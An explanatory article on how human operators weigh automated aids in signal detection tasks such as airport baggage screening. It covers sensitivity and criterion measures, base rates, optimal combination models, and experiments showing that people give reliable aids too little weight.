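# Automation Complacency and Over-Reliance in Aided Signal Detection

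## Detecting signals with an automated aid: the basic terms

Automated aids help people look for things that are rare or hard to detect, such as a weapon in a suitcase, an engine fault or a defect in AI-written code. Both the aids and their users make mistakes. A user may follow an aid too readily, discount it too heavily, or gradually stop checking it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured these errors for decades, and their results seem at first to conflict. People who give a good aid their full attention in the laboratory usually use it too little, while people who have other work to do miss its failures. Nearly all the terms needed to explain these results can be introduced with a single task.

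A screener at an airport checkpoint looks at X-ray images of cabin bags, a few of which contain a knife. For each image, a computer displays "threat" or "clear", and the screener then either lets the bag through or sends it for a search. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, gave participants a task much like this one, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Airports can buy aids that find and highlight guns and knives in X-ray images. *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes these systems and an eye-tracking experiment on, among other things, whether screeners focus less when they have one.

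The screener is the *operator*, the person who makes the final judgment. The computer is the *aid*, and the knife is the *signal*. The X-ray image is the *raw data*, which the operator can inspect regardless of what the aid displays. The word on the screen is a *cue*, and its form is the *cue format*. Other aids present the cue as a number, a confidence level or a frame around the suspicious spot. *Dependence* means how strongly the aid's output influences the operator, without implying that the influence is too strong or too weak.

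### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory represents an operator's impression of an item as a single number, the evidence. For a baggage screener looking for knives, the evidence is how much a bag looks like it contains one. Bags with knives produce higher values on average, but a knife can lie edge-on beneath a laptop, and the ribs of an umbrella can look like blades. The values for each kind of bag therefore spread out into a bell curve, and the two curves overlap, so no cut-off separates them completely. The screener still has to choose a cut-off, called the *criterion*, and reports a knife whenever the evidence exceeds it.

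Four outcomes are possible. Reporting a knife that is there is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Reporting a knife in a harmless bag is a false alarm, and passing a harmless bag is a correct rejection. The *hit rate* (HR) is the share of knife bags that the screener reports, and the *false alarm rate* (FAR) is the share of harmless bags that the screener reports. Those two rates fix the other two, and two measures follow from them:

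d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −0.5 × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and proportions below one half give negative values. *Sensitivity*, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The measure c locates the criterion relative to the point where the curves cross. Negative values of c are liberal (the operator reports a signal on weak evidence) and positive values are conservative.

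Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the harmless curve peaks at 0, the signal curve peaks at 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is 0.5. The area above the criterion is 93.32% of the signal curve (the hit rate) and 30.85% of the harmless curve (the false alarm rate). The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. Suppose the screener then raises the criterion to 1.5 because a supervisor complains about needless searches. The hit rate falls to about 69% and the false alarm rate to about 7%. Sensitivity is still 2 and only c has changed, from −0.5 to +0.5, so someone who looked only at the hit rate would wrongly conclude that the screener had become much worse at seeing knives.

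The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters for remedies as well as for scoring. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the criterion, and remedies that act on the criterion would not help an inspector whose sensitivity had dropped.

The separation is only as good as its assumptions, though. d' is independent of the criterion when both curves are normal and equally wide, and baggage images seem to break the second condition. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners judge images under their normal standard and then under instructions to be more liberal. Measured d' went down under the liberal instructions, when it should have stayed put. A likely reason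 is that prohibited items vary a good deal in difficulty, which widens the signal curve. An alternative measure allows for this:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(HR) − s × z(FAR)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the signal curve, and with s = 1 the formula reduces to d'. With s set to 0.6, d<sub>a</sub> stayed constant across the two instructions. A second experiment, in which 124 security officers rated their confidence, gave an s of 0.5, and Sterchi and colleagues advise reporting d<sub>a</sub> with that value alongside d'. The choice of measure matters for aids because an aid that makes screeners more willing to report a threat could lower their measured d' without reducing their ability to detect one.

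### The aid as a detector

Nothing in this account requires the detector to be a person. An aid also turns an image into some quantity of evidence, compares it with a threshold and gives an answer, so it has a d' and a criterion of its own. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, built their aid straight from the theory. Their participants had to tell whether a speckled image contained more orange or more blue, with orange counting as the signal. For each image the program drew a random evidence value from a bell curve centred on +1.5 for orange images or −1.5 for blue ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and answered "orange" if the value came out above 0. That gives a d' of 3 and a c of 0, which works out to a hit rate of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 6.7%. (The hit rate is the same as in the first worked case above, where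 d' was only 2. The difference is all in the false alarms.)

Designers choose the threshold of a real machine. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, report that current explosives detectors for cabin bags have hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%. The low ends of those ranges together give a d' of about 2.2 and a conservative c of +0.4. The high ends give a d' of about 2.1 and a liberal c of −0.2. Two such machines would be almost equally good at telling bombs from harmless objects, but the liberal one would give screeners more false alarms and miss fewer bombs. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, write that designers usually prefer the liberal setting because it catches more targets, and accept the extra false alarms.

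### Predictive value and base rates

Hit and false alarm rates describe what an aid does given the contents of the bag. The screener has the opposite problem, since the screener sees the aid's answer and wants to know the contents. Two further quantities address that. *Positive predictive value* is the probability that a signal is present given an alert, and *negative predictive value* is the probability that none is present given no alert. Both depend on the base rate p, the share of all items that are signals:

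Positive predictive value = (HR × p) / [HR × p + FAR × (1 − p)]

Negative predictive value = [(1 − FAR) × (1 − p)] / [(1 − FAR) × (1 − p) + (1 − HR) × p]

Take an aid with a 93.3% hit rate and a 6.7% false alarm rate, and run 10,000 bags past it.

| | Half the bags hold a knife | 2% of the bags hold a knife |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with a knife | 5,000 | 200 |
| Alerts on bags with a knife | 4,665 | 187 |
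| Alerts on harmless bags | 335 | 657 |
| Knives with no alert | 335 | 13 |
| Harmless bags with no alert | 4,665 | 9,143 |
| Positive predictive value | about 93% | about 22% |
| Negative predictive value | about 93% | about 99.85% |

The aid is identical in both columns, but the second has more harmless bags. The aid flags 6.7% of the 9,800 harmless bags, or about 657, and 93.3% of the 200 bags with knives, or about 187, so nearly four alerts in five are false. That share is easily confused with the false alarm rate, which remains 6.7%. The aid is still useful in the second column, because an alert raises the probability of a knife from 2% to 22%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 0.15%.

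A base rate of 2% is high for an airport, where real threats are extremely rare. Checkpoints raise the apparent rate to about 2–4% by projecting stored images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and by sending testers through with dummy items, as Huegli and colleagues explain. If one bag in a million held a knife, the aid in the table would produce roughly 72,000 alerts for every knife it found. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) examined the same problem with collision warnings in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. The share of warnings that are false rises as the danger becomes rarer.

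Accuracy alone does not show all this. In their own experiment, Huegli and colleagues used an aid with a 75% hit rate and a 9% false alarm rate, and 4.2% of the images contained explosives. The aid was right on 90% of the images, but an aid that never sounded an alarm would have been right on almost 96%. By the same figures, only about 27% of its alarms were correct. The team had already tested 122 screeners with aids of differing quality in Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger's *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), and concluded that d' and positive predictive value together describe an aid better than accuracy alone.

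### Too much weight, too little weight

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for two errors in using automation. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms, often because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored the base rate. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

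In the terms of signal detection, misuse corresponds to *over-reliance*, giving the aid more weight than its accuracy warrants, and disuse to *under-reliance*, giving it less. The important word in both definitions is "warrants". Without some standard for how much weight an aid deserves, nobody can tell from an operator's behaviour which error is occurring, or whether there is an error at all. (Ideal weighting, which the next section derives, provides that standard.)

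Agreement with an aid is not evidence of over-reliance. Suppose a screener working alone has a d' of 2 and an unbiased criterion, and so judges 84% of bags correctly, with mistakes unrelated to those of an aid that is right 93% of the time. A screener who never looked at the aid would still agree with it on about 80% of bags, because both are usually right. When they disagreed, the aid would be right about 72% of the time, so a screener who looked at it and agreed more often could well be using it better.

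The usual behavioural measures share this ambiguity. In Meyer's terms, compliance is acting as if a signal is present when the aid alerts, and reliance is acting as if no signal is present when it does not. Huegli and colleagues measure compliance over all alarms, true and false, so a high figure may reflect either blind trust or screeners' own ability to see the bombs.

A single case of following an aid into a mistake is weak evidence of over-reliance. If the image is a blur, half the bags hold knives, and an aid that is 93% accurate displays "clear", letting the bag through is the better choice, though it will be wrong about one time in fifteen. Similarly, when an alert's positive predictive value is 22%, a screener who overrules most alerts after looking properly at the images may be giving the aid the right weight. How many alerts a screener should overrule also depends on the consequences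 of each error, because a missed weapon may do far more harm than a needless search that wastes a few minutes.

### Two meanings of "signal"

Experimenters have studied aids in two arrangements, and they use the word "signal" differently in each. In an item-by-item study, such as the knife and speckled-image experiments, the operator judges every item with both the raw data and the aid's cue in view. The signal is the knife or the orange image, whether or not the aid caught it.

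In a supervisory study, the automation does the detecting, and the operator monitors it while doing other work. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, had 120 people without pilot training run a multi-window flight simulation and notice when the automation malfunctioned. The signal in these studies is a fault that the automation missed. When the automation works, the operator has nothing to report, and checking the raw data takes attention away from the other work. That other work seems to matter a great deal. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that detection was very efficient when monitoring was the participants' only task, however reliable the automation was.

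The airport example becomes a supervisory task if the 844 bags with alerts in the table's second column go straight to a hand search and the screener monitors the rest while also answering passengers' questions. The screener's signals are now the 13 knives that the aid missed, scattered among more than 9,000 bags. Their base rate is just under 0.15%, which equals one minus the aid's negative predictive value. Improving the aid's hit rate would make these signals even rarer.

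Hit rates from the two arrangements therefore measure different things. If the supervising screener misses half of those 13 knives, the hit rate for the supervisory task is 50%, but the aid and the screener together have still caught almost 97% of all the knives.

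## The best possible use of an aid, and how to compute it

A screener sometimes sees the word "clear" on the display and something that looks like a knife in the bag. The best policy uses both pieces of evidence, because always following the aid or always ignoring it would waste one of them. A screener over-relies or under-relies on the aid by giving it more or less weight than this policy does.

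Many studies of AI advice use a simpler test, in which people rely on an aid appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this test leads to contradictions. When people using an AI system do better than they would alone but worse than the system alone, they seem to have given the system too little weight. Yet in several experiments with that result, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the test counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows the relevant probabilities.

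A different standard compares the overall accuracy of the operator and the aid. Under this standard, which Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, attributes to Dzindolet and colleagues, operators err if they distrust an aid that is more accurate than they are or trust one that is less accurate. The standard is easy to apply, but it ignores differences between items. A screener who is right less often than the aid may still be nearly certain about a blade in plain view, and the rational standard takes that certainty into account.

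### The contingent criterion model

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) describes the rational way to use a yes-or-no aid. After the aid gives its output, the operator inspects the raw data, using a lower criterion after an alert and a higher one after a "clear". For example, a screener may order a search for a vague dark shape after an alert, but after a "clear" should require something that looks much more like a knife.

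To find how far the criterion should move, start with the probability that the bag holds a knife given only the cue, p(signal | cue). After an alert this is the aid's positive predictive value, and after a "clear" it is one minus the negative predictive value. The image then supplies evidence of its own. At any evidence value x, the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the harmless curve is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often knife bags look like this than harmless bags do. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds from the cue by the likelihood ratio gives the odds from both sources together. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should report a knife whenever those combined odds are better than even. That happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds

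β = [1 − p(signal | cue)] / p(signal | cue)

It remains to turn β into a position on the evidence scale. Put zero where the two curves cross, so that the harmless curve peaks at −d'/2 and the signal curve at +d'/2, with d' being the operator's own unaided sensitivity. For normal curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is simply d' × x. The best cutoff is therefore

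c* = ln(β) / d'

Suppose an operator has a d' of 2, an unbiased aid has a d' of 3, and half the items are signals. This is close to Bartlett and McCarley's speckled-image experiments, where participants working alone called about 82% of the orange images and 14% of the blue ones orange. The aid's hit rate is 93.3% and its false alarm rate is 6.7%, so after an alert the chance of a signal is 93.3%. β is then 0.067 / 0.933, or about 0.072. Dividing its logarithm, −2.64, by the operator's d' gives the best cutoff after an alert, −1.32. The same steps give +1.32 after a "clear". The harmless curve peaks at −1, so after an alert this operator should report a signal even on evidence slightly weaker than a typical harmless item produces.

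The operator now has two hit rates, one after each cue, and the overall hit rate is a mixture of them. The aid alerts on most signals and misses the rest, and each group meets a different criterion. The American Psychological Association hosts a short derivation, *Online Supplement 1*, that writes this out, along with the matching mixture for false alarms:

HR* = Φ(d'/2 − c<sub>alert</sub>) × HR<sub>aid</sub> + Φ(d'/2 − c<sub>clear</sub>) × (1 − HR<sub>aid</sub>)

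FAR* = Φ(−d'/2 − c<sub>alert</sub>) × FAR<sub>aid</sub> + Φ(−d'/2 − c<sub>clear</sub>) × (1 − FAR<sub>aid</sub>)

Here Φ reverses z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. In the example, the operator confirms 99.0% of the signals that the aid flagged and rescues 37.5% of those that it missed:

HR* = 0.990 × 0.933 + 0.375 × 0.067 = 0.949

The false alarm rate is 0.051, so the pair's d' is z(0.949) − z(0.051) = 3.27. This is the sensitivity that a single detector would need to produce the same hit and false alarm rates. Over 1,000 items, the operator alone would make about 159 mistakes, the aid alone 67, and the two together 51.

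The aid errs on 67 of the 1,000 items. This ideal operator catches 25 of those errors, accepts the other 42, and wrongly overrules the aid about 10 times. That record would look like over-reliance under the test that Guo and colleagues reject, although no operator with the same eyesight and aid could do better on average.

### Other ways to combine the two judgments

Bartlett and McCarley compared this optimum with six other models, several of which come from research on pairs of people making joint decisions. Their predicted performance ranges from better than any yes-or-no aid allows to worse than simply obeying the aid.

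*Optimal weighting* requires an aid that reports its evidence as a number. The operator adds the aid's number to their own impression, after multiplying each by a weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for the operator and 3 for the aid, in proportion to their sensitivities. The peaks of the combined curves are then 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 units apart. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √(2² + 3²), or about 3.61. Dividing 13 by 3.61 gives a d' of 3.61, and no other weights give a higher one. In general,

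d' = √(d'<sub>operator</sub>² + d'<sub>aid</sub>²)

*Uniform weighting* gives both numbers the same weight, which spares the operator from having to know who is better:

d' = (d'<sub>operator</sub> + d'<sub>aid</sub>) / √2

In the example, uniform weighting gives a d' of 3.54, nearly as good as optimal weighting. It does worse when the two detectors differ widely in sensitivity. If the operator's d' is 1, uniform weighting gives 2.83, which is lower than the aid's d' alone.

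The other four models need only yes-or-no answers. Under the *no/no* rule, the pair reports "no signal" only if both say so, which means that either one can raise the alarm:

HR = 1 − (1 − HR<sub>operator</sub>)(1 − HR<sub>aid</sub>)

FAR = 1 − (1 − FAR<sub>operator</sub>)(1 − FAR<sub>aid</sub>)

A mirror-image *yes/yes* rule requires both detectors to report a signal, and has the same d' when both are unbiased. Under the *best decides* rule, the more sensitive detector makes every decision, so the pair's d' is the larger of the two.

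The last two models settle disagreements by chance. In the *coin flip* model the operator sides with the aid half the time, so the pair's hit rate is the average of the two hit rates, and likewise for false alarms. In *probability matching* the operator sides with the aid as often as the aid is right, here in 93.3% of disagreements. With R as the aid's accuracy,

HR = R × HR<sub>aid</sub> + (1 − R) × HR<sub>operator</sub>

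FAR = R × FAR<sub>aid</sub> + (1 − R) × FAR<sub>operator</sub>

For the operator with a d' of 2 and the aid with a d' of 3, all seven come out as follows.

| Strategy | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Mistakes per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3.61 | 36 |
| Uniform weighting | 96.1% | 3.9% | 3.54 | 39 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 94.9% | 5.1% | 3.27 | 51 |
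| No/no | 98.9% | 21.5% | 3.09 | 113 |
| Best decides (aid alone) | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.00 | 67 |
| Probability matching | 92.7% | 7.3% | 2.91 | 73 |
| Coin flip | 88.7% | 11.3% | 2.42 | 113 |
| Operator alone | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.00 | 159 |

The yes-or-no cue accounts for the gap between 3.61 and 3.27. The aid displays "threat" whether the evidence barely crosses its threshold or far exceeds it, so the operator cannot tell which alerts deserve more doubt.

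Ranking by d' can mislead, as the no/no rule shows. Its d' is higher than the aid's, yet it makes as many mistakes as flipping a coin. Nearly all of its mistakes are false alarms, because each detector adds its own. With these numbers, the rule beats obeying the aid only if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

Coin flipping and probability matching are worse than obeying the aid because the operator overrules it regardless of how strong the evidence is. The aid is usually right when the two disagree, so most of the overruling does harm. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) give a simpler example in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* An aid is right 70% of the time and its user 60%. The user considers each piece of advice and rejects half of it at random. This leaves less time to solve the problem, so the user is right on only 40% of the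 rejected cases. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, worse than either alone.

Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps, though perhaps less than one might hope. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, accuracy rises to 66%, still below the 70% from accepting everything. In another of their examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad. Accuracy is then 68%, better than either achieves alone. Whether an operator should overrule an aid at all therefore depends heavily on how well they can tell when it is wrong.

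### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Both errors can now be expressed numerically in two useful ways. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, divide how far the operator's criterion moves between an alert and a "clear" by how far it should move. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a lower ratio means too little trust in the aid, and a higher ratio means too much.

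In the worked example, the two cutoffs should be 2.64 apart. An operator who moves the criterion half that far gets a d' of about 2.95, slightly below what the aid achieves alone, and one who moves it twice as far gets about 3.05. Ignoring the cue entirely gives the operator's own d' of 2, and always obeying it gives the aid's d' of 3. Under-reliance lowers d' more than over-reliance here because the aid is the better detector. When the aid is much worse than its user, over-reliance is the greater risk, and Meyer and Kuchar find that it can push performance below what the user would achieve unaided.

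Guo and colleagues instead count decisions, defining the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up siding with the aid. In the example, the ideal operator's first impression conflicts with the aid on about 204 of 1,000 items, and the operator sides with the aid in 83% of those cases. An operator who settles disagreements by coin flip sides with it in 50% and so under-relies on it. The "best decides" strategy sides with it in 100%, which counts as over-reliance even though the aid is by far the better detector, because the operator should sometimes overrule it when their own evidence is strongest.

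Probability matching also over-relies on the aid, siding with it in 93% of disagreements. It leads to 73 mistakes per 1,000, compared with the ideal of 51. An operator who sided with the aid just as often, but overruled it on the items with the strongest contrary evidence, would make about 56. Following the aid too often therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap, and following it on the wrong occasions accounts for the rest. Guo and colleagues call these two parts *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*, and they divide each by the most that collaboration could gain over the better detector alone. That gain is about 16 mistakes per 1,000 here, so the reliance loss is 0.33 and the discrimination loss is 1.06. A sum above 1 means that the pair did worse than the better detector would have done alone.

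The two losses need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the aid is may correct how often they follow it, but it doesn't help them spot which of its answers are wrong.

### When an operator is worth adding

How much a person can add depends on how the two sensitivities compare. Keep the aid's d' at 3. With an operator d' of 1, the best possible pair reaches barely more than 3.00, so the operator might as well stay out of it. With an operator d' of 2 the pair reaches 3.27, and with 3 it reaches 3.89. Meyer and Kuchar computed such optima for many combinations and likewise found the largest gains where the person and the aid are about equally good. They fitted a formula to the results:

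d' ≈ √(d'<sub>operator</sub>² + d'<sub>aid</sub>² − 0.3 × d'<sub>operator</sub> × d'<sub>aid</sub>)

This is the expression for optimal weighting, minus a deduction for the information lost by reducing the aid's output to a yes-or-no cue. For the worked example it gives √11.2, or 3.35; the exact value is 3.27. Some discrepancy is expected because the formula is a fitted curve and applies to an aid whose threshold the designer has chosen to maximise the pair's sensitivity, whereas the aid in the example is unbiased. The formula is accurate enough for a quick estimate of whether a human check could be worthwhile.

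### Rare signals and unequal costs

So far half the items have been signals and both mistakes have been equally bad, and neither is true at an airport. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the general rule, which is to choose the criterion with the highest expected value. Let p be the base rate, and let h, m, a and j be the payoffs for a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. Then

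expected value = p × [h × HR + m × (1 − HR)] + (1 − p) × [a × FAR + j × (1 − FAR)]

Raising the criterion lowers both rates, and the expected value peaks where the likelihood ratio equals

β = [(1 − p) / p] × U, where U = (j − a) / (h − m)

U is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, each measured relative to a correct response to the same item. For an aided operator, p(signal | cue) replaces p, and the cutoff is still ln(β)/d'.

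If only 2% of bags hold knives, and misses and false alarms count equally, the best cutoffs for the same aid and operator become +0.63 after an alert and +3.26 after a "clear". The screener should be conservative even after an alert, because most alerts are false. Out of 10,000 bags with 200 knives, this policy finds about 121 knives and sends 34 harmless bags for a search. It minimises the total number of mistakes, but it would be unacceptable at a checkpoint because it lets 79 knives through.

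Now suppose that missing a knife is 49 times as bad as a needless search. U is then 1/49, which cancels the odds of 49 to 1 against a knife, and the cutoffs return to −1.32 and +1.32. The screener finds about 190 of the knives but also makes roughly 500 needless searches. Both policies are optimal, for different values of U. An observer who knows only the screener's hit and false alarm rates cannot call either policy a mistake without deciding how much worse a miss is than a needless search.

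The cutoffs are 2.64 apart in both versions of the airport case, as they were when half the items were signals. Meyer and Kuchar show that the best difference in ln(β) between the two cues depends only on the aid's hit and false alarm rates. Base rates and costs move both criteria up or down together. An operator with a higher d' should shift less on the evidence scale to produce the same difference in ln(β). Experimenters can therefore judge whether someone's criterion shifts enough without knowing how that person values each outcome.

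The shift need not be the same size in both directions. In an example of Meyer and Kuchar's, the person and the aid both have a d' of 1, the aid is liberal (c = −0.3), and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The person's best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and +0.31 after none. An alert therefore moves the cutoff by 0.63, and the absence of one moves it by 1.01. The difference arises because a liberal aid gives alerts readily, which makes an alert weaker evidence of a signal than the absence of an alert is of noise.

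### What "optimal" takes for granted

Every number above assumes that the operator and the aid make mistakes independently, given the true contents of the item. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to flight decks and control rooms where a person and an automated monitor watch the same process. Meyer and Kuchar build on that approach and include the correlation between the two sources as one factor in the pair's sensitivity. They expect real aids and operators often to receive correlated information. A knife lying edge-on, for example, could easily fool both. The aid then helps less, so an optimum that assumes independence may be too high a standard. The next section discusses by how much.

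A second assumption is equal variance, but Sterchi and colleagues found that baggage images seem to violate it. With unequal variances, the rule about combined odds still holds, but ln(β)/d' no longer gives the right cutoff. The formulas also assume that an alert changes only the operator's criterion, not the operator's sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which alerts may also have changed sensitivity, perhaps because people look harder at an item after an alert. An operator whose sensitivity rises after an alert could do better than the optimum the formulas give.

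To set the contingent criterion, the operator must know the base rate, the aid's hit and false alarm rates, their own sensitivity, and the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms. For optimal weighting, they must also put their own impressions and the aid's numbers on a common scale and average them on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley consider it unsurprising that people fall short of that. They told participants that the aid was 93% accurate, but a working screener may never learn an aid's accuracy, because missed knives are seldom discovered. Operators can therefore fall short of the optimum as easily because they lack information as because they wrongly distrust the aid.

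Even so, experimenters need an upper limit on performance, and this remains the usual one. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, compared aided performance with an optimal strategy while varying task difficulty and the aid's reliability.

The formulas penalize wrong decisions but leave out the work of making a decision. Inspecting an X-ray image takes time, and Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that an aid too weak to raise sensitivity might still be worth having if it saves effort. For an operator with a second task, the best policy may be to leave some items unexamined, and finding that policy requires a different calculation.

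## How well people use an aid when it has their attention

The optimum in the previous section assumes an ideal operator who knows every probability and never lapses. Experimenters have compared real people with this optimum under conditions that should favour them: participants have a single task, know how accurate the aid is, and work without time pressure. Even so, people with a good aid usually give it too little weight.

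### Three experiments with a 93% accurate aid

Bartlett and McCarley ran three such experiments with the speckled images described earlier, in which orange counted as the signal. They recruited 40, 37 and 36 people at Flinders University in Australia. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour and a 48% chance of being the other, so the two kinds of image looked much alike. A cover story presented the images as samples of a fictional mineral. The researchers told participants that the aid was 93% accurate and that they could disagree with it whenever they wished.

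After practice, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. On aided trials, the aid's answer appeared for one second, and then the image stayed on the screen until the participant responded. After every trial, a message showed whether the response was right. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second it gave only the colour, which made little difference. The third experiment also added a score, with five points for each correct answer and minus five for each mistake.

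The aid helped, raising d' by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. In the first, participants working alone caught 82% of the orange images and called 14% of the blue ones orange. With the aid, those rates were 90% and 10%. Over 1,000 images, half of them orange, mistakes would fall from about 160 to about 100. But the aid alone would make only 67, so participants would have done better by copying its answer every time.

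To measure the shortfall, Bartlett and McCarley used each participant's unaided d' to calculate the aided d' that person would have achieved with each of the seven strategies from the previous section. They then subtracted the person's actual aided d'. The resulting error is positive when participants did worse than they would have with the strategy.

| Strategy | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | All data |
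|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.06 | +0.98 | +0.97 | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | +0.97 | +0.90 | +0.88 | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| No/no | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Best decides | +0.37 | +0.25 | +0.24 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

The +0.75 for the optimal contingent criterion means that the same people, with the same eyesight and the same yes-or-no answers, could have had a d' 0.75 higher than they did. Since the aid had raised their d' by 0.48, they collected roughly two fifths of the gain on offer. The +0.37 for "best decides" is the price of not simply obeying the aid. The −0.23 for the coin flip is more flattering, because it shows that participants beat someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement. (The weighting strategies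 need a number from the aid, so nobody in Experiment 2 could have used them.)

Probability matching, in which the operator sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements, came closest to the participants' d'. Its error in Experiment 1 had a 95% interval of −0.04 to +0.36, so the data from that experiment could not distinguish the participants' d' from the strategy's. However, the participants' criteria suggest that they reached nearly the same d' with a different strategy. Someone who sided with the aid that often would have had cutoffs about 4.0 apart after "orange" and after "blue", but the participants' cutoffs were only 1.26 apart.

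Bartlett and McCarley therefore recommend probability matching only as a forecasting tool. A designer who knows the d' of the unaided operator and of the aid can use the formula to estimate roughly how well the two will perform together, and so judge whether the aid is worth its cost.

### Other tasks, and better and worse aids

That forecast was optimistic for baggage screening. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley repeated the comparison with knives in X-ray images, again with a 93% accurate aid. Across three experiments, they varied when the aid's answer appeared relative to the image, how sure participants could be about the target, and how common knives were. These changes made little difference. Performance was closest to the coin flip, the least efficient strategy they considered. The operator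 in the previous section's worked example would make 73 mistakes per 1,000 items with probability matching and 113 with coin flipping.

People matching faces have done no better. Carragher and Hancock (2023) ran five experiments in which participants decided whether two images showed the same person, with help from an automated facial recognition system. The assisted participants consistently performed worse than the system did alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that performance was again closest to the predictions of the least efficient models.

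*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's ability to tell the images apart, yet people used those aids very inefficiently and used the 60% aid close to optimally.

People's higher efficiency with worse aids is partly a matter of arithmetic. An operator with a d' of 2 makes 159 mistakes per 1,000 items alone. Ideal use of a 60% aid would prevent only 5 of them, compared with about 65 for an 85% aid and 125 for a 96% aid. Someone who ignored every aid would therefore be close to ideal with the 60% aid but far from ideal with the 96% one. Bartlett (2018) likewise explains, in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier account of this work, that efficiency rises as the aid gets worse only because the best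 strategy comes closer to ignoring it. The result is not evidence that people understand poor aids better than good ones.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues then varied both the difficulty of the task and the quality of the aid, assigning 127 participants to different combinations. Aided performance in *Leaving money on the table* was always below the optimum. The shortfall in accuracy was substantial, and it was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had the most to gain from help.

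### Why a good aid gets too little weight

One explanation is that people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to the data from all three experiments and estimated the average criterion at −0.54 after "orange" and +0.60 after "blue". The best positions would have been −1.19 and +1.19. The estimated criteria were therefore 1.14 apart instead of 2.38, a ratio of 0.48 on Meyer and Kuchar's scale, where 1 is ideal.

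A rival explanation is random deference, in which the operator adopts the aid's answer on some trials and ignores it on the others, regardless of what the image looks like. Coin flipping and probability matching are special cases, with deference rates of 50% and 93%.

The explanations differ over what happens when the aid answers "blue" and the image looks strongly orange. An operator who shifts the criterion too little will overrule the aid, and more readily than if the image looked faintly orange. An operator who defers at random is equally likely to defer with either image. The difference matters in practice because random overruling mostly does harm, as the previous section showed.

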